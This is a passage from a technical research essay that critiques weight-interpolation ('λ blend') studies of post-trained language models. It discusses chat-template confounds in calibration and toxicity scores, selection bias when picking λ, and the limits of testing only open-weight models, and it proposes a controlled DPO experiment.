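The base end of the path can also mislead, because some developers put instructions and answers into the pretraining data. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruct versions. Qwen2.5's developers included instruction data in pretraining, while Gemma-2's kept it out.

Xu tested one trait, the use of analogies. For each model, Xu averaged the internal activations on prompts that asked for an analogy and subtracted the average on prompts that asked for a literal explanation. Xu then added this difference to the model's activations while it answered a literal prompt, to see whether it would produce an analogy. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following, and the table shows the combined score.

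| Family | Base | Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 1.36 to 1.88 | 3.52 to 3.90 | 1.99 to 2.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 2.57 to 3.05 | 3.14 to 3.23 | 0.09 to 0.66 |

Gemma-2 changes a lot on this trait from base to instruct, while Qwen2.5 changes little. If the same holds for side effects, a sweep that starts from a Qwen base model will miss those that pretraining had already caused and underestimate the family's alignment tax.

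The evidence that instruction data explains the order is weaker. Xu lists Llama-3.1 as trained on plain text prediction, like Gemma-2, yet its gap is much closer to Qwen's than to Gemma-2's. The combined score also includes instruction-following, so a base model that ignores the question scores badly even if it handles analogies well.

Comparing an SFT model with its DPO version avoids the problem of instruction data in the base model, because both had the same pretraining. A researcher who needs a base model can look for a checkpoint from before the instruction data was added, which in Olmo 3 happened in the later part of pretraining.

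### Testing every model in the same format

Testing each model in its usual format, with a chat template for the instruct model and plain text for the base model, changes the weights and the prompt at the same time.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects in six pairs of models. It tests the base models on plain text and the instruct models with and without the template. The table shows ECE on MMLU, and the last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

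| Model | Base, plain | Instruct, plain | Instruct, template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7. Most of the increase therefore comes from the weights, but in both Llama models the template accounts for about half of it. The template may raise ECE partly because models report more confidence in an answer when it appears in their own turn. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence on a verbal scale, the models' ratings averaged 27 points higher out of 100 for an answer in the assistant's turn than for one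 in the user's.

The wording of the question changed slightly along with the template, and wording can matter more than the template. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares the expected calibration error of two confidence signals. Moving the cue "Answer:" into the assistant's turn changed the difference between the two errors by 0.031 on average, while changing the instruction changed it by 0.175.

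Giving every model plain text can make the comparison unfair to chat models. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), which tests models on job applications, the chat template raised Llama-3.1-8B's validity score from 0.622 to 0.781 and Gemma-2-2B's from 0.287 to 0.576. But in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the template lowered accuracy on all six models.

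The safest approach is to test every model in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* does this for base and aligned models, and *As a Language Model* (2026) does the same to study how models refer to themselves. If tuning has about the same effect in both formats, the format didn't cause it. Sometimes only the direction of the effect is the same. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), Qwen2.5's instruct models agreed with a reference ranking more than their base models did in both formats, but the template made the measured margins of two of the instruct models much larger.

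### The jumps near λ = 1

Format matters especially for the curves Hu and colleagues published, because many of them jump between the last blend and the released model. In the table, ECE is measured on MMLU-Pro, and the other rows are percentages. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and a higher score is safer.

| Model and test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 (release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.191 |
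| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 7.8 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECE | 0.063 | 0.231 | 0.277 | 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 8.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 58.1 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

Llama's ECE is the clearest case. 96 percent of the rise occurs in the last step, although accuracy is 37.72 percent both before and after it. Either the model's behaviour really changes sharply just before the released weights, or the researchers tested the blends and the released models differently, for example by giving only the released models a chat template.

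The published descriptions leave both possibilities open. In the versions of October 2025 and July 2026, Hu and colleagues say that they followed the standard prompt settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, but they don't say which models received a template. The template was optional for each model submitted to the leaderboard, as shown by a user's request to resubmit a model without it (pankajmathur, *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*). It is also optional in lm-evaluation-harness, the testing program that Hu's team used. According to the program's *chat templates* page, switching the template on also turns the worked examples into earlier turns of a conversation by default.

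The jumps come at the same point in different model families and on unrelated tests, which suggests a difference in testing. The Qwen scores on ToxiGen also suggest this, since all nine blends score between 57.8 and 59.3, with no sign of a rise, while the release scores 82.8.

The IFEval scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain by differences in the weights. The linear blends of Qwen2.5-7B score 50.1 percent at λ = 0.5, between 32.7 and 36.4 percent for λ from 0.6 to 0.8, and 56.9 percent at 0.9. The spherical blends have nearly the same weights, but their scores rise steadily from 51.4 to 58.0 percent between λ = 0.5 and 0.8. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear and spherical blends at λ = 0.5 have identical accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, so they must be almost the same model, but they score 20.0 and 24.8 percent on IFEval.

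The results above λ = 1 are harder to explain this way. Gemma-3-12B's ECE on MMLU-Pro is 0.430 at λ = 0.9, 0.533 at 1 and 0.548 at 1.1. If only the released model had received a template, ECE should have dropped back at 1.1. So either Gemma's jump is real, or the researchers also used the template for the models above λ = 1. The template would also have to affect Llama more than Sanz-Guerrero's team found. In their tests, the template added 0.049 to Llama's ECE on MMLU, while the jump here is 0.127, though on a harder test.

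A researcher could decide between the explanations by running the merging program for Llama at λ = 1 and testing the result in the same way as the blends. The result should match the released weights exactly. An ECE near 0.19 would mean that the jump is real, and an ECE near 0.07 would mean that the testing caused it. If the jump is real, further blends at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 would show where it happens.

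The answer affects the study's main finding. If testing caused Llama's jump, post-training barely changed the model's calibration on MMLU-Pro, and most of the blends' advantage over the release would disappear if both were tested with the same prompts. The testing might also partly explain why the blends followed instructions poorly.

If the toxicity jump is real, using a blend carries a safety risk. At λ = 0.9, Gemma has lost about two thirds of the safety gain from post-training and Qwen has lost all of it. Hu and colleagues reply that the base model is already public and that no blend is less safe than the base model. Their figures don't quite support the second claim. Every Qwen blend scores slightly worse than the base model on ToxiGen, and most score higher on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, where the highest-scoring blend reaches 62.5 percent and the base model 60.8. These differences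 are small and may be noise. But a blend follows instructions better than its base model, so equal scores on these two tests wouldn't mean it was equally safe.

### λ is not a measured dose

Even with identical prompts, λ measures only the share of the weight change applied, and a behaviour can change at a very different rate. Wu and colleagues blended the instruct version of Qwen3-4B (λ = 0), which answers directly, with the thinking version (λ = 1), which first reasons at length. They tested the blends on IFEval and AIME'25, a mathematics competition.

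| λ | AIME answers with explicit reasoning (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | IFEval score (%) | IFEval answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.6 | 83.5 | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 52.2 | 79.7 | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 71.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 1,556 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 2,091 |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Up to about λ = 0.4, the blended models hardly ever reason explicitly, though their answers to the IFEval prompts become much longer. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the share of answers with explicit reasoning rises from almost none to almost all. Above 0.6, the AIME answers grow longer and accuracy soon levels off. In a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the middle stage ran from 0.5 to 0.8, so the same λ can produce different behaviour in Qwen3 models of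 different sizes.

Some paths are more even than this. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) blended instruct and reasoning models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and found that reasoning length changed smoothly. A researcher therefore has to measure each behaviour along each path.

A sudden change can still fit the idea that λ acts as a dose. In the ideal case, the log-odds change linearly with λ, and a steep slope looks like a jump in the percentages. If the log-odds of explicit reasoning rise by 5 with every tenth of λ, the share of such answers can go from 1 percent to 62 percent to 99.6 percent in two steps.

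The reward gives a stricter test. Differentiating the average reward under the ideal formula, π₀ · exp(λr/β), with respect to λ gives

dE[r] / dλ = Var(r) / β

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward among the blend's answers. A variance is never negative, so the average reward can't fall as λ rises. If it does fall by more than measurement error, the blends have departed from the ideal.

Other measures have no such guarantee. IFEval wasn't the reward in anyone's training, so its dip in the middle of Wu's path doesn't disprove the guarantee. The dip does show that a halfway blend isn't always a milder version of the tuned model.

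### What a recovery can show

A blend is a model nobody trained, so neither its faults nor its strengths are evidence of what light tuning would produce. At λ = 0.4, for example, Wu's blend follows instructions worse than either of the models it combines, and its answers are more than three times as long as the thinking model's. The sampling settings don't explain the lower score, which stayed between 69.7 and 71.3 percent across the twelve combinations the researchers tried.

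Blending also can't identify which of tuning's changes caused a loss of diversity, because it weakens all of them at once. If a blend regains some of the lost diversity, this shows only that moving the weights back toward the starting model reversed part of the loss. Some recovery is guaranteed somewhere on the path, because at λ = 0 the blend is the starting model.

The recovery may not even depend on undoing the tuning, because almost any disturbance to a model's weights can make it less confident. A random weight change of the same size is a good control. Xu used a similar control for activations, where random vectors of the same length left the score of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 instruct model at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

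A researcher could do the same with weights by taking the tuned model and moving each weight matrix as far as the blend moved it, but in a random direction. If ECE falls as much as it did with the blend, the recovery isn't specific to undoing the tuning. If only the real blend lowers ECE, the direction matters, but finding the cause still requires changing the training, as the experiments with one-sided answers and swapped preference pairs did.

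### Choosing λ on the test questions

Hu and colleagues test nine blends on each benchmark and report the best. This favours blends that score high by luck. If all nine were equally accurate, and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer would seem about 1.5 points better than it is. Real blends are tested on the same questions and have similar weights, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

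Using the suggested default of λ = 0.5 avoids having to choose a value, and the study's tables show how well it performs. The figures below are the spherical blends' average gains over the better parent, in percentage points, across the seven models with full results.

| Benchmark | Best of nine blends | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| GPQA | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| BBH | +0.4 | −0.3 |

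The default λ keeps most of the gain on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, but almost none of it on GPQA, a much smaller test. Some of the difference may not be luck, because the best λ may vary between models. To separate luck from real variation, a researcher could choose λ on half of the questions and report the score on the other half.

Splitting a benchmark protects against luck, but not against a selection set that is too narrow. For example, in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on Turkish recordings and built a small selection set from the same sources as the training data. On that set, one of the fine-tuned models had an error rate of 7.52 percent, compared with 7.79 and 8.00 for two unmodified models. On another team's benchmark, which included 20 kinds of noise and compression, the unmodified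 model beat every fine-tuned version in every group of conditions.

Gündüz recommends selecting models on data from an independent source and fixing the rule for accepting a model in advance. The experiments cover only speech, and Gündüz only conjectures that the results extend to other kinds of model, but the reasoning applies to blends too. Choosing λ for good calibration on exam questions doesn't show whether the blend is well calibrated on medical advice, or whether it gives in to users more easily.

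### Open weights only

Outsiders can measure a closed model's behaviour, but they can't blend two versions of it without the weights. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their largest model has 27 billion parameters.

Size alone makes it risky to apply the results to the strongest closed models. In all three families that Sanz-Guerrero's team tested, the larger model's ECE rose by at most about half as much as the smaller one's. For example, it rose by 0.36 in Gemma-3-4B but 0.14 in Gemma-3-27B. The increase might therefore be smaller still in much larger models. But closed models' post-training also differs from that of open models in ways the companies don't fully publish, so the trend may not continue. A company could settle this for its own models by running the sweep internally and publishing the curve without releasing the weights.

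### A proposed experiment

The following design is the author's own proposal, not an established protocol. It tests whether λ acts as a dose of preference tuning and checks for each of the errors above except the dependence on open weights.

The endpoints are Tülu 3's checkpoints from just before and just after DPO. They share the same pretraining and SFT, and neither has had later reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's Instruct line would make a good second case because DPO strongly affected its diversity.

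A published checkpoint comes from a single training run, so the researchers first repeat DPO from the SFT model with the original data and penalty β, using five random seeds. They then train with five seeds at each of 4β, 2β and 1.33β, which correspond to λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the ideal case, for a total of 20 DPO runs. At each of these three values of λ, they compare four kinds of model.

| Model | How to make it | What it tests |
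|---|---|---|
| Weight blend | Apply the share λ of DPO's weight change | The method itself |
| Retrained model | Run DPO with penalty β/λ | Whether λ acts as a dose |
| Logit mix | Run both endpoints and mix their logits | Whether a mismatch comes from blending weights |
| Random control | Move the DPO model as far as the blend did, in a random direction | Whether any recovery is specific to undoing DPO |

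They also test a merged copy at λ = 1, which must score the same as the DPO model. Every model gets the same prompts, first in Tülu 3's chat template, which both endpoints were trained on, and then as plain text.

The tests should cover behaviours that preference tuning is known to change in some models. For calibration, the researchers record accuracy, average confidence and ECE. For diversity, they measure how much the correct answers differ in meaning. For sycophancy, they record the gap and push for suggested answers, and how often the model gives up a correct answer after an objection. They also score the answers with the original DPO run's implicit reward, using Rafailov and colleagues' formula.

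If the researchers also want to recommend a blend, they should decide how to choose it before looking at any results. For example, they could choose the blend with the lowest ECE among those that keep at least 95 percent of DPO's gain in instruction-following. They should then choose λ using one set of questions and report its performance on a set from a different source.

If λ acts as a dose, each blend should behave like the model retrained at the matching penalty on every measure. The researchers need to decide in advance how large a mismatch would count as evidence against the dose interpretation. One reasonable threshold is a difference of more than twice the standard deviation across seeds, in the same direction, at two or more of the three values of λ. A fall in average reward as λ rises would also be evidence against it.

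If the weight blends don't match the retrained models, the logit mixes can help show why. If the logit mixes do match, the logits don't change linearly with the weights, and λ measures the strength of preference tuning only for logit mixing. This outcome is plausible because weight blending did worse than logit mixing on Liu and colleagues' Zephyr models. If neither kind of blend matches, the retrained models may not have reached the optimum the theory assumes. To check, the researchers should continue some of the DPO runs until the reward stops changing, then repeat the comparison. If the mismatch remains, λ doesn't measure the strength of preference tuning in these models, even if some of the blends are useful.
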